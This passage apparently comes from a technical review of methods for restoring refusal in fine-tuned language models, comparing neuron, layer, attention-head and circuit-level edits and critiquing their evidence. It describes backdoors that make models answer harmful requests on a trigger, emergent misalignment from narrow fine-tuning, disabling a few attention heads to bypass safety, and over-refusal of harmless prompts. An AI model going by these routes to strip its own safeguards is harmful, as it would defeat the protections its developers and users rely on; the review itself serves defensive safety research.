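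The results were weaker for Llama after GSM8K training. The repair cut its harm rating from 3.95 to 1.94 and its accuracy only from 54.2% to 53.2%, but 45% of its answers still had no refusal phrase, down from 58%. The repaired model seems to have given many answers that were less harmful but still weren't refusals.

Han and colleagues also repaired one model in stages, starting with general harmful prompts and then adding prompts about animal abuse, child abuse and terrorism. At each stage, they changed only neurons they hadn't already edited. The last stage changed less than 1% of the parameters, which suggests that different kinds of harm involve many of the same neurons.

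They conclude that earlier improvements persist through later stages. GPT-4o's ratings mostly support this, but the search for refusal phrases doesn't. On privacy prompts, the share of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 34% to 14% after the first stage but was 36% after the last.

To test their choice of layers, Han and colleagues selected extra neurons in other parts of the network. Layers 10 to 15 gave the best results in Llama, while the lowest and highest layers gave much smaller improvements. This supports the choice of layers, but it is little evidence for the choice of neurons because there was no comparison with random neurons from the same layers.

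### Deleting weights that suppress refusal

The methods so far aim to strengthen weights that support refusal, but the weights that need changing may be ones that suppress it. SLDR's layer scores suggested this, since strengthening layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model refuse less.

In *Antidote* (2024), Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues set the weights they judge harmful to zero after fine-tuning. Harmful weights are difficult to tell from protective ones, because a weight that is important on harmful prompts may help the model either refuse or comply, and a score based on size alone can't distinguish the two. Descriptions of Antidote even disagree about which kind it deletes, with Yang and colleagues calling the deleted weights harmful and Yi and colleagues calling them critical for safety.

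In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by looking for weights that support a different ability. They studied models already trained to reason step by step, including two small DeepSeek-R1 models. The one based on Llama gave harmful answers to 33% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and the one based on Qwen did so for 45%.

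Li, Si and colleagues suspected that strong reasoning habits were masking the model's ability to refuse. Adding safety reminders or examples of refusals to the prompt lowered the Llama-based model's harmful answers from 33% to between 17% and 27%, which showed that it could still refuse. The same additions also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 88% to between 75% and 81%.

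To test their suspicion, they scored every weight with Wanda:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Each weight's score is its absolute value multiplied by the total size of its inputs, so a weight of 0.5 whose inputs have a total size of 4 scores 2, while a weight of −1 whose inputs have a total size of 1 scores 1. The researchers listed the 40% of weights that scored highest on reasoning problems, removed any that were among the top 30% on safety examples, and deleted the weights still on the list from each model. Harmful answers became much rarer in both models, whereas deleting a random 20% of the weights had no clear effect.

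If the result holds, refusal returns because a competing response has been removed. The weights that need changing would then be neither those that produce refusals nor those that fine-tuning weakened, so a search limited to safety-supporting neurons could miss the best place to intervene.

But the experiment has several weaknesses:

- The two lists may overlap a little or a lot, so the deletion could cover anything from 10% to 40% of the weights. Li, Si and colleagues don't report the actual share, so the random deletion may not match it.
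- They chose the cutoffs by results on JailbreakBench and built their safety examples from AdvBench. They then tested the models on the same two benchmarks.
- They don't report how well the pruned models reason or write. A badly damaged model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind.
- They note that developers didn't build the R1 models from aligned chat models. It is therefore unclear which original safety mechanism the reasoning training could have masked.

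The random deletion partly addresses the concern about general damage, but a better control would delete the same number of weights that matter for another ability, such as translation.

In their method, SafeReAct, Li, Si and colleagues use the pruned model as a teacher rather than as the final model, because it has lost the weights that matter most for reasoning. They train LoRA adapters on every fifth layer of the reasoning model so that its hidden states match the pruned model's on harmful prompts and stay the same on reasoning problems.

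In four reasoning models, this reduced harmful answers to at most 1% on both benchmarks and lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by no more than two points. In a medical version of Llama 3, harmful answers to JailbreakBench fell from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. A search for refusal phrases found refusals to at most 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

SafeReAct's final repair is a low-rank change to layers spread across the network, so its success doesn't show that a fine-grained edit is enough. The selected weights help define how the repaired model should respond, but training can produce that response using other weights.

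### Retraining selected neurons

Other methods train the selected units instead of assigning them new values. SN-Tune (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that matter when the model processes harmful requests, for example by switching neurons off, and trains only those. SET (2026) trains 1% of the weights for 100 iterations and lowers the ASR of unaligned models by over 50%. This shows that a small edit can add safety to a model that has had no safety training, which isn't quite the same as restoring safety that fine-tuning damaged.

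Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, apply the idea directly to fine-tuned models. Neuron Selective Tuning works on whole neurons in the feed-forward blocks, each of which corresponds to a column of a weight matrix:

1. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and record each neuron's highest activation on each prompt.

2. In each layer, they train a linear probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from these activations. The probe gives neuron $i$ a weight $w_i$, which they compare with the layer's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

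$$z_i=\frac{w_i-\mu}{s},\qquad \text{select neuron } i \text{ if } z_i>3 \text{ and } w_i>0$$

3. They group the selected neurons into clusters with similar patterns of activation across the prompts.

4. They freeze the model and train one update for each cluster. If neuron $i$ belongs to cluster $c(i)$, its new weights are

$$W'_{:,i}=W_{:,i}+U_{:,c(i)}$$

5. They add the finished updates to the model's weights, so the repaired model is no slower than before.

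Suppose a layer's probe weights have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A neuron with a probe weight of 0.09 has $z=4$ and is selected, but one with 0.05 has $z=2$ and is not. If two selected neurons share a cluster and have weights (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.3), a shared update of (0.1, −0.2) changes those weights to (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.1).

In the main experiments, the training set contained 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless questions with helpful answers. To repair a fine-tuned model, Behrouzi and colleagues reuse the neurons and clusters they found in the original model and train only new updates.

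The method trains 0.4 million parameters per model on average, but it changes more weights than that because every neuron in a cluster receives the same update. Training each selected neuron separately would take 5.3 million parameters, so the edit changes that many weights, which is still only about 0.07% of an average model in the study.

Behrouzi and colleagues repaired ten publicly available models that developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine, finance and programming. On 1,000 disguised harmful requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, and no repaired model exceeded 1.6%. For a financial model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR fell from 72.2% to 0.2%.

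These are the lowest rates of any neuron-level method here, but most of the improvement goes beyond restoring the original models' safety. Those models already had an average ASR of 44.5%, so fine-tuning added only about nine percentage points. NeST reversed that increase and also made the models far more resistant to disguised requests than the originals.

It is also unclear whether the repaired models kept their special skills, because Behrouzi and colleagues report no scores on the medical, financial or other fine-tuned tasks. They measured general ability only after applying NeST to models that hadn't been fine-tuned for those tasks:

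| Test | Before NeST | After NeST |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| ARC (science questions) | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| MMLU | 60.9% | 57.2% |

Changing 0.07% of the weights lowered the ARC score by almost five points, a noticeable loss, so even a very small edit can affect performance on ordinary tasks. Behrouzi and colleagues describe this and the other losses as minor.

Over-refusal was only 0.9% on 500 harmless prompts, but this was an easy test. The prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples, and few such questions sound harmful.

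The name "safety neurons" may also not fit all of the selected neurons. The probes had to separate harmful requests from reasoning questions, which differ in topic and style as well as in harmfulness, so some of the neurons may respond to topic or style.

SN-Tune did much worse than NeST in the same study. On ten models without task-specific fine-tuning, it raised the average ASR from 44.5% to 50.4%, while NeST lowered it to 1.1%, about the same as full fine-tuning. SN-Tune lowered the ASR on a different set of disguised requests, but only from 38.7% to 33.2%. Behrouzi and colleagues ran SN-Tune themselves and may not have found its best settings. Still, SN-Tune trained far more weights than NeST, so it can't have failed because the edit was too small.

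Selecting neurons more strictly made NeST less effective. The average ASR was 0.54% with a threshold of $z>2$, 1.1% with the usual $z>3$, and 3.7% with $z>4$. Training a separate update for every neuron instead of one per cluster lowered the average ASR from 1.1% to 0.3%. In NeST, finer localization and training fewer parameters therefore both reduced safety, although even the highest average ASR was low.

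Behrouzi and colleagues never trained random neurons, so their experiments don't show that the neurons selected with the probe work better than others. Training on 10,000 refusals might restore safety through many different sets of neurons, just as SLDR's refusal training worked almost equally well in other layers. A control could test this by training randomly chosen neurons on the same examples, with the same number of neurons and clusters in each layer.

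### Important neurons and damaged neurons

Wei and colleagues' deletion experiment did not settle whether repairing only the weights that matter for refusal would restore it after fine-tuning. A simple example shows why this repair might fail.

Suppose a model refuses when the signals from five neurons add up to at least 10. In the aligned model, the signals are 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 14. Deleting the first two neurons leaves 6, so the model no longer refuses, which shows that those neurons are important. Suppose fine-tuning instead leaves those two unchanged but reduces the other three to 0, 0 and 1. The total is 9, and the model again fails to refuse. Resetting the two important neurons has no effect, because they haven't changed. Resetting the third neuron would restore refusal, and so would training the first to send a signal of 5.

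There is evidence that real models behave somewhat like this. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning doesn't fully protect a model, as Yi and colleagues note. If fine-tuning weakened refusal only by changing those neurons, freezing them should have prevented the damage.

The example may also explain why NLSR depends on amplified weights. NLSR identifies its safety region from the reference model, so the region contains weights that matter for safety whether or not fine-tuning changed them. Transplanting ordinary aligned values can undo only the damage inside that region, while amplified values can also compensate for damage elsewhere, much like raising the first neuron's signal to 5. NeST, which selects its neurons in the original model, can compensate in the same way through training.

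The gradient rule of Yang and colleagues is closer to a search for damage, because it selects a weight only if fine-tuning changed it and reversing the change should bring the model's response to harmful prompts closer to the original. That may be why resetting at most 4% of the weights to their original values worked so well, while NLSR needed amplified values. The two studies used different models, tasks and safety judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running both selection rules on the same damaged model, with the original weights as the only replacement values, would test this explanation directly.

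## Restoring safety through circuits and attention heads

Most neuron-level methods produce a list of units to edit. Refusal may instead depend on how components pass information to each other, and tracing those connections might reveal places to repair that are missing from such a list. Researchers have good tools for finding circuits but have rarely used them to repair a damaged model.

### What makes a set of components a circuit

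Suppose one attention head detects that a request is harmful, and a feed-forward block several layers later turns this signal into a refusal. A list of important neurons might include parts of both, but a circuit also includes the connection between them, so researchers can test whether the whole circuit is enough to produce the refusal.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe such a test. They run a model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and on a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet". They then repeat the clean run, but every connection outside the circuit carries its activity from the corrupted run. If the model still prefers "are" to "is", the circuit is faithful. With $b$ and $b'$ as the whole model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ as the circuit's score, they compute

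$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

If the full model scores 0.8, the baseline −0.6 and the circuit 0.66, the circuit recovers 1.26 of the 1.4-point gap between the baseline and the full model, so its faithfulness is 90%. Hanna and colleagues found that two circuits can share most of their components and still differ in faithfulness, so finding most of the right components does not guarantee a faithful circuit.

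### Scoring connections with EAP-IG

Corrupting connections one at a time is slow because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of corrupting each connection all at once. It multiplies the change in a connection's signal by the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that signal.

The estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose a connection carries a signal of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss falls steadily from 2 to 0 as the signal rises from 0 to 2, then stays at 0. Corrupting the connection would raise the loss by 2, but EAP gives it a score of zero because the gradient at 4 is zero.

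Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts in numerical form. In the example, five steps would sample the gradient at signals of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, where the gradient is −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is −0.4, so the score is (0 − 4) × (−0.4) = 1.6, close to the true effect of 2. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, samples the gradient at the middle of each step instead, which is more accurate without extra computation.

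*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP-IG needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. Choosing that prompt is easy for grammar but much less obvious for refusal, and the choice affects which circuit the method finds.

### From contrasting prompts to a weight update

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses EAP-IG to choose which weights to edit. The method, C-ΔΘ, adds refusals in one category at a time: crime, hate, health, legal or sexual content.

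1. They start with pairs of similar prompts, such as "Write three adjectives that describe a day" and "Write three words for plotting a heist".
2. They add the opening of a refusal to each harmful prompt for the clean run, and the opening of a compliant answer for the corrupted run.
3. They use EAP-IG to score the output channels of the feed-forward blocks. Each channel is one of the numbers that a block adds to the hidden state, along with the weights that compute it. They keep the 15% or 20% of channels with the highest average absolute scores.
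4. They train one copy of the model to refuse the harmful prompts and another to comply, changing only the weights in those channels.
5. They subtract the complying copy from the refusing one and add the difference to the original model:

$$\theta'=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta^+-\theta^-)$$

The calculation works like RESTA's, with $\alpha$ setting the strength, but it compares two trained copies and leaves every weight outside the selected channels unchanged. Anyone reproducing the method will have to tune $\alpha$, because the paper lists both 3.0 and 0.7 for the same Llama model and category.

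The edit covers less than 5% of the model's weights, but NeST changed only about 0.07%. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 20% selection contains 25,395 channels, or roughly 360 million weights, which is about 4.5% of the model. Kasliwal and colleagues reduce the scores to a ranking of channels, so their "circuit" contains no connections and is in practice another list of important units.

EAP-IG may favor channels that help the model continue a refusal over those that determine whether it refuses, because it measures the next word after the added opening has already settled that question. This would fit the channels' location in Llama-3.1-8B. Most are in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, whereas layer scaling and lockstep patching both pointed to the middle of the network. Kasliwal and colleagues instead suggest that early layers form the relevant representations and the last layer commits the model to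 an answer.

The selections for any two categories shared about 73% of their channels, compared with 20% expected by chance. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusal uses largely the same components across categories. But they used the same refusal and compliance openings for every category, which could explain some of the overlap.

### Refusal by category, over-refusal and utility

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate edited model for each category. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as how to format an answer.

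| Edited category | Target prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2% | 73.9% |
| Crime | 42.2% → 83.6% | 2.6% | 73.0% |
| Hate | 61.8% → 83.6% | 1.0% | 74.3% |
| Health | 12.2% → 51.4% | 10.8% | 68.9% |
| Legal | 4.4% → 42.6% | 6.2% | 68.9% |
| Sexual | 8.4% → 63.8% | 7.2% | 65.4% |

The edits worked well for crime and hate. For health, the model still answered about half of the target prompts and refused a tenth of harmless ones. That is a high rate of over-refusal for ordinary instructions that don't sound dangerous. Kasliwal and colleagues report a maximum over-refusal rate of 12.8% across six models and five categories, but their results include a Gemma 2 model at 15.8%.

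They also say that the edited models retain their utility. In Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU and GSM8K scores changed by at most 1.2 points, but IFEval scores fell by 5 to 8.5 points in three of the five edited versions. In Gemma-3-4B, IFEval scores changed by less than one point.

The edits were less selective than the method's name suggests. On a separate benchmark, the Llama model edited for crime went from refusing 50% of health prompts to 90%, although there were only ten such prompts, and from refusing 65% of legal prompts to 100%. These broader refusals could help restore general safety, but they would be a problem for a company that wants its model to refuse help with crime and still discuss health.

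Kasliwal and colleagues used C-ΔΘ to install a chosen refusal policy in intact chat models. They didn't test it on models that fine-tuning had damaged, so whether it can restore a lost policy is unknown. Many of the new refusals also go beyond the original models' behavior. For example, one of the "harmful" legal prompts asks for three terms that define a court verdict, which a safe model has no obvious reason to refuse.

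### How much the choice of channels matters

Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit with the lowest-scoring channels, keeping the number of channels, the training data and the strength the same. Each cell shows refusal of target prompts, then of harmless ones.

| Category | Llama-3.1-8B, highest-scoring | Llama-3.1-8B, lowest-scoring | Gemma-3-4B, highest-scoring | Gemma-3-4B, lowest-scoring |
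|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 83.6% / 2.6% | 65.0% / 1.2% | 90.8% / 2.8% | 79.8% / 2.8% |
| Hate | 83.6% / 1.0% | 74.6% / 1.0% | 91.0% / 1.2% | 87.0% / 0.6% |
| Health | 51.4% / 10.8% | 19.0% / 0.8% | 52.2% / 9.6% | 62.6% / 26.4% |
| Legal | 42.6% / 6.2% | 18.8% / 1.6% | 36.8% / 11.2% | 27.2% / 8.2% |
| Sexual | 63.8% / 7.2% | 46.2% / 1.8% | 74.2% / 3.2% | 70.6% / 3.2% |

In Llama, editing the highest-scoring channels added much more refusal than editing the lowest-scoring ones at the same strength. It also caused more over-refusal in four categories, so a stronger edit to the lowest-scoring channels might close some of the gap. In Gemma, the lowest-scoring channels worked nearly as well as the highest-scoring ones for hate and sexual content. Training seems able to add refusal in many places, as it could in SLDR's layers.

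Kasliwal and colleagues also compared C-ΔΘ with a version that edited the same feed-forward matrices without selecting channels. For crime in Llama, the version without selection refused 86.0% of target prompts but also 15.4% of harmless ones, while C-ΔΘ refused only 2.6% of harmless ones. For sexual content, however, the version without selection refused fewer harmless prompts (3.8% against 7.2%) at the same level of target refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute C-ΔΘ's advantage to the choice of channels. But they trained the other version with LoRA for 25 epochs on about 4,000 examples, and C-ΔΘ without LoRA for eight epochs on a smaller set, so the difference in training could also explain it.

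### Copying 17 attention heads into a damaged model

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that disabling a small number of attention heads can bypass a model's safety, and treats this concentration of safety as a weakness. It could also be useful for repair, because only a few heads might need to change.

A small exploratory experiment in 2026 tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward blocks, then copied the original model's activity into each promising unit and measured the shift toward safe answers on multiple-choice questions. The experimenter then added units one at a time, rejecting any that changed an unrelated science score too much, and ended up with a set of 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

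A language model then rated answers to 36 new medical questions, with the method that produced each answer hidden. The crosscoder in the table is a tool for finding internal features that differ between two models.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Damaged model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Original activity in 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
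| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Edit to one crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Copying the activity brought the model close to the original. Among the alternatives, few-shot prompting, which puts example answers in the prompt, clearly beat the two techniques that change internal activity. Few-shot prompting needs no access to the model's internals, so any repair that requires a long search should at least outperform it.

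The choice of heads mattered. The chosen heads shifted the multiple-choice score by 8.0 points on the model's internal scale, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. They also shifted the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so some of the effect may be a general shift toward the original model. In a damaged Llama-3.1-8B, the same approach raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the experimenter loosened the limit on changes to the science score. The original model gave 24 safe answers.

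This intervention changed activations, not weights, and required running both models together. It may be hard to turn into a weight edit, because the experimenter reports that fine-tuning changed only feed-forward weights. If so, the 17 heads still had their original weights, and resetting them would do nothing. A permanent repair would have to restore the feed-forward weights or train the heads to compensate.

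### Whether separately damaged models share heads

If different kinds of harmful training affected the same heads, a developer could find those heads once and reuse the result. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for this overlap in models with emergent misalignment, where training on harmful examples in one narrow area leads to harmful behavior in unrelated areas. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice.

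For each version, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied one head's output at a time from the damaged model into the original and measured how far this moved the hidden state at layer 23 in the misaligned direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three models, and any two models shared seven of their top ten. With 368 heads, chance would produce almost no overlap.

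Haseeb and Tahir tested whether these heads affect behavior by replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

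The random sets had as many heads in each layer as the selected set, which makes them a strong control, though the test used only nine prompts. The selected heads clearly contributed to the misalignment, but replacing them didn't fully remove it.

The overlap is weaker evidence that all three versions were damaged in the same place. They came from the same original model, and Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Similar rankings might therefore reflect the shared model and text as well as similar damage. Different random seeds might also give different heads, and circuits can move during training. As in the 17-head experiment, Haseeb and Tahir left the weights unchanged, and they note that their method can't identify which weight updates caused the misalignment.

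### Editing the weights of a circuit in a damaged model

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an actual circuit repair. It gives each neuron an on-off switch and uses gradient descent to learn which switches to turn off. This evaluates the neurons together instead of ranking them by separate scores. Switching off a neuron is equivalent to setting its weights to zero, so the result is a weight edit.

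They applied the method to backdoors. In one experiment, fine-tuning had taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Switching off 0.13% of the neurons lowered the attack success rate on an unfamiliar set of prompts from 96.1% to 5.5% in Llama and from 89.5% to 6.3% in Qwen. GSM8K accuracy fell by 1.7 points in Llama and 3.3 points in Qwen. The paper's headline result, a drop from 100% to 0.4%, is for a different backdoor that made Llama refuse harmless requests.

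Yu and colleagues also removed a backdoor by training only the circuit, which is about 1% of the weights. This worked about as well as LoRA or full fine-tuning, so restricting training to the circuit made the edit smaller but not more effective.

A backdoor is an unusually easy target because the search used examples with the trigger, and the same prompts without it showed how the model should behave. Ordinary fine-tuning damage has no trigger to separate good behavior from bad, and it may involve many small changes that also help with the new task.

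There is therefore some direct evidence that editing a circuit can remove a backdoor, but none from these studies that it can restore refusal after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing particular knowledge from a model through its circuits is a different task, so success there wouldn't fill this gap. To test restoration directly, researchers would need to find a refusal circuit in a damaged model, edit only the circuit's weights, and compare the result with the same edit to a random set of weights of equal size. They should check that the circuit is faithful before editing it, since C-ΔΘ shows how easily a circuit search can end in a ranked list of channels.

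## Methods of different granularity compared in the same setting

Most of the results come from separate experiments, so a difference between two methods may be due to the model, the training data or the judge instead of the size of the edit. Three studies ran methods of different granularity on the same models. The best method edited the whole model in one study and two layers in another. In the third, training selected neurons worked about as well as training every weight.

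### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and two neuron methods

Behrouzi and colleagues compared NeST with other kinds of safety training on ten chat models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. The table gives average attack success rates (ASR). The main test used 1,000 disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, with Qwen3Guard as the judge. In the last two columns, either the judge or the prompts differ from the main test.

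| Method | What it trains | Numbers trained | Main test | Llama Guard as judge | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.5% | 17.0% | 38.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 7,617 million | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | Low-rank update | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| NeST | Clusters of neurons | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| SN-Tune | Neurons | 116 million | 50.4% | 11.2% | 33.2% |

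NeST and SN-Tune both select neurons, but their scores on the main test differ by 49 points, while NeST and full fine-tuning score almost the same. Whether a method selects neurons is therefore a poor predictor of how well it works. SN-Tune made seven of the ten models less safe than they were with no extra training.

NeST's result is good evidence that a small edit can be enough. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and NeST used the same 20,000 examples for five epochs. NeST had a lower ASR than full fine-tuning on five models, a higher ASR on four and the same ASR on one.

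NeST's lead over LoRA is less certain. On the main test, NeST did better on all ten models. LoRA did worst on Qwen2.5-7B (19.2%) and Phi-4 (17.8%), where its adapters were smallest, at 0.5 and 0.6 million parameters. Adapter size alone can't explain the gap, because NeST trained only 0.4 million parameters in each of these models and reached 0.6% and 1.3%. But on the other set of prompts, LoRA scored 0.8% and 1.4% on the same two models, about as good as NeST's 1.4% and 0.9%.

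The adapter sizes are also puzzling. A rank-1 adapter should have more parameters in a larger model, but the listed count is 3.3 million for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.5 million for Qwen2.5-7B. Either the LoRA settings differed between models or some of the counts are wrong.

The results depend heavily on the judge. With Llama Guard, NeST's average lead over LoRA shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.5, and LoRA does better on four of the ten models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR is 67.6% for SN-Tune and 0.6% for NeST with Qwen3Guard, but 2.4% and 8.1% with Llama Guard. The three best methods keep the same order on average across judges, but SN-Tune's rank and the order on individual models can change, so Behrouzi and colleagues' description of the order as stable is only partly right.

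This comparison also doesn't test restoration, because the ten models were undamaged. Behrouzi and colleagues used only NeST to repair damaged versions. They also measured general ability only for NeST, which lowered scores on three tests by between 0.9 and 4.9 points. Without the same scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA, we can't tell whether the smaller edit preserved more of the model's ability, which is the main reason to prefer a smaller edit.

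### Whole-model repair against edits to single weights

The one-example study by Zhang, He and colleagues reports utility for every method. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless database queries, which raised its ASR from 0% to 15.4%, and compared their repair with several others.

| Method | What it changes | ASR | Task score | MMLU | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 | – |
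| One-example tuning | Probably every weight | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8 | 1 minute |
| DirectionAlign | Resets selected weights | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9 | 80 minutes |
| Antidote | Deletes selected weights | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1 | 2 minutes |

In this comparison, DirectionAlign refers to the method by Yang and colleagues that resets up to 4% of the weights to their original values. The coarsest repair restored the most safety, kept the most utility and was the fastest, although its time seems to exclude the search for the example, which a developer needs to do only once.

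The two methods that edit single weights differ by almost nine points of ASR, so how a method changes weights matters as well as how finely it selects them. Resetting a weight restores a value that worked before, whereas deleting it also removes whatever the original model used it for. The two methods also select their weights differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from deletion.

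DirectionAlign performed well even when a rival group ran it. Its task score fell by 2.6 points in this comparison, close to the 2.9% average loss that Yang and colleagues reported, and it removed most of the unsafe answers in both studies.

The damage was mild, however. Zhang, He and colleagues also tested models whose ASR exceeded 95% after harmful training, but they reported only their own repair method on those. Resetting selected weights might do relatively better or worse when the damage is more severe.

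### Two layers against coarser and finer edits

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar comparison to test SLDR, which trains two layers and uses a router to send only suspicious prompts through them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 1,000 examples. The harmful score is the share of answers that were unsafe. This score and the movie-review accuracy are each averaged over five training sets, in which 0% to 20% of the examples were harmful. The other two accuracies come from single models trained on 10% harmful data.

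| Method | Harmful score | Movie reviews | News topics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 11.54% | 92.39% | 83.0% | 72.1% |
| SLDR | 0.08% | 92.32% | 83.0% | 72.1% |
| One-example tuning | 4.14% | 90.55% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Antidote | 1.50% | 84.86% | 71.5% | 69.1% |

SLDR clearly produced the safest model, with a harmful score below the original model's 1.50%. Antidote only returned the score to that original level, and one-example tuning left it higher. When the model had been trained on movie reviews with no harmful examples, one-example tuning even raised the harmful score from 1.6% to 3.4%.

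SLDR's accuracy is weaker evidence about the size of its edit, because the router normally leaves the repaired layers off for harmless questions. With the layers on for every prompt, accuracy on news topics was 72.7%, below the 76.0% for one-example tuning and close to Antidote's 71.5%. That model had trained on 1,500 examples instead of 1,000, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the router probably accounts for most or all of SLDR's lead on this task.

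The order reverses on mathematics, where one-example tuning scored 3.2 points higher than both SLDR and no repair. Five of the six other defenses in the study scored higher than SLDR there. SLDR passes harmless questions back to the fine-tuned model, so any damage that fine-tuning did to the model's abilities remains.

### Where the rankings reverse

One-example tuning was safer than Antidote in the study that introduced one-example tuning, but less safe in the SLDR study. The ranking also changes between models within the SLDR study. Each table cell gives the share of unsafe answers, followed by the task score. The SLDR rows are for movie reviews with 10% harmful data.

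| Study and model | One-example tuning | Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| One-example study, Llama-2-7B | 0.0% / 99.4 | 10.8% / 92.5 |
| SLDR study, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% / 90.5 | 1.6% / 84.8 |
| SLDR study, Llama-3-8B | 2.8% / 92.0 | 0.8% / 88.3 |
| SLDR study, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% / 93.8 | 1.9% / 93.2 |
| SLDR study, Mistral-7B | 15.1% / 92.8 | 7.1% / 92.9 |

The utility results are more consistent. One-example tuning had the higher task score in four of the five rows and about the same score in the other. Antidote also lowered task performance by about seven points in the main comparison of each study. Deleting weights seems to hurt task performance considerably, at least with Antidote's method of choosing them, even though it selects them one by one.

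Results can vary more between studies than between methods. Zhang, He and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.0% on HEx-PHI for Llama-3.1-8B after one-example tuning, in every fine-tuning setup in their main results. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used the same model, benchmark and repair, but found that 15.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 11.0% before the repair. They also reported a harmful score of 51.1% on their usual test prompts when one-example tuning followed full fine-tuning. The two groups used different fine-tuning data and judges, and the second group may not have reproduced the repair exactly.

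The difference between the two methods is larger than the variation between random seeds. Over four seeds, the harmful score ranged from 3.9% to 4.5% after one-example tuning and stayed at or below 0.2% with SLDR.

### How much depends on the training method

The comparisons above change the training method along with the region. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used small adapters throughout and varied the training method. They made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B unsafe with six training methods, then tried to repair each damaged model with the same six methods.

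Four of the methods, including LoRA, used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The other two used pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe. One of these, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimizes this loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_c)}{\rho(y_r)}\right),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

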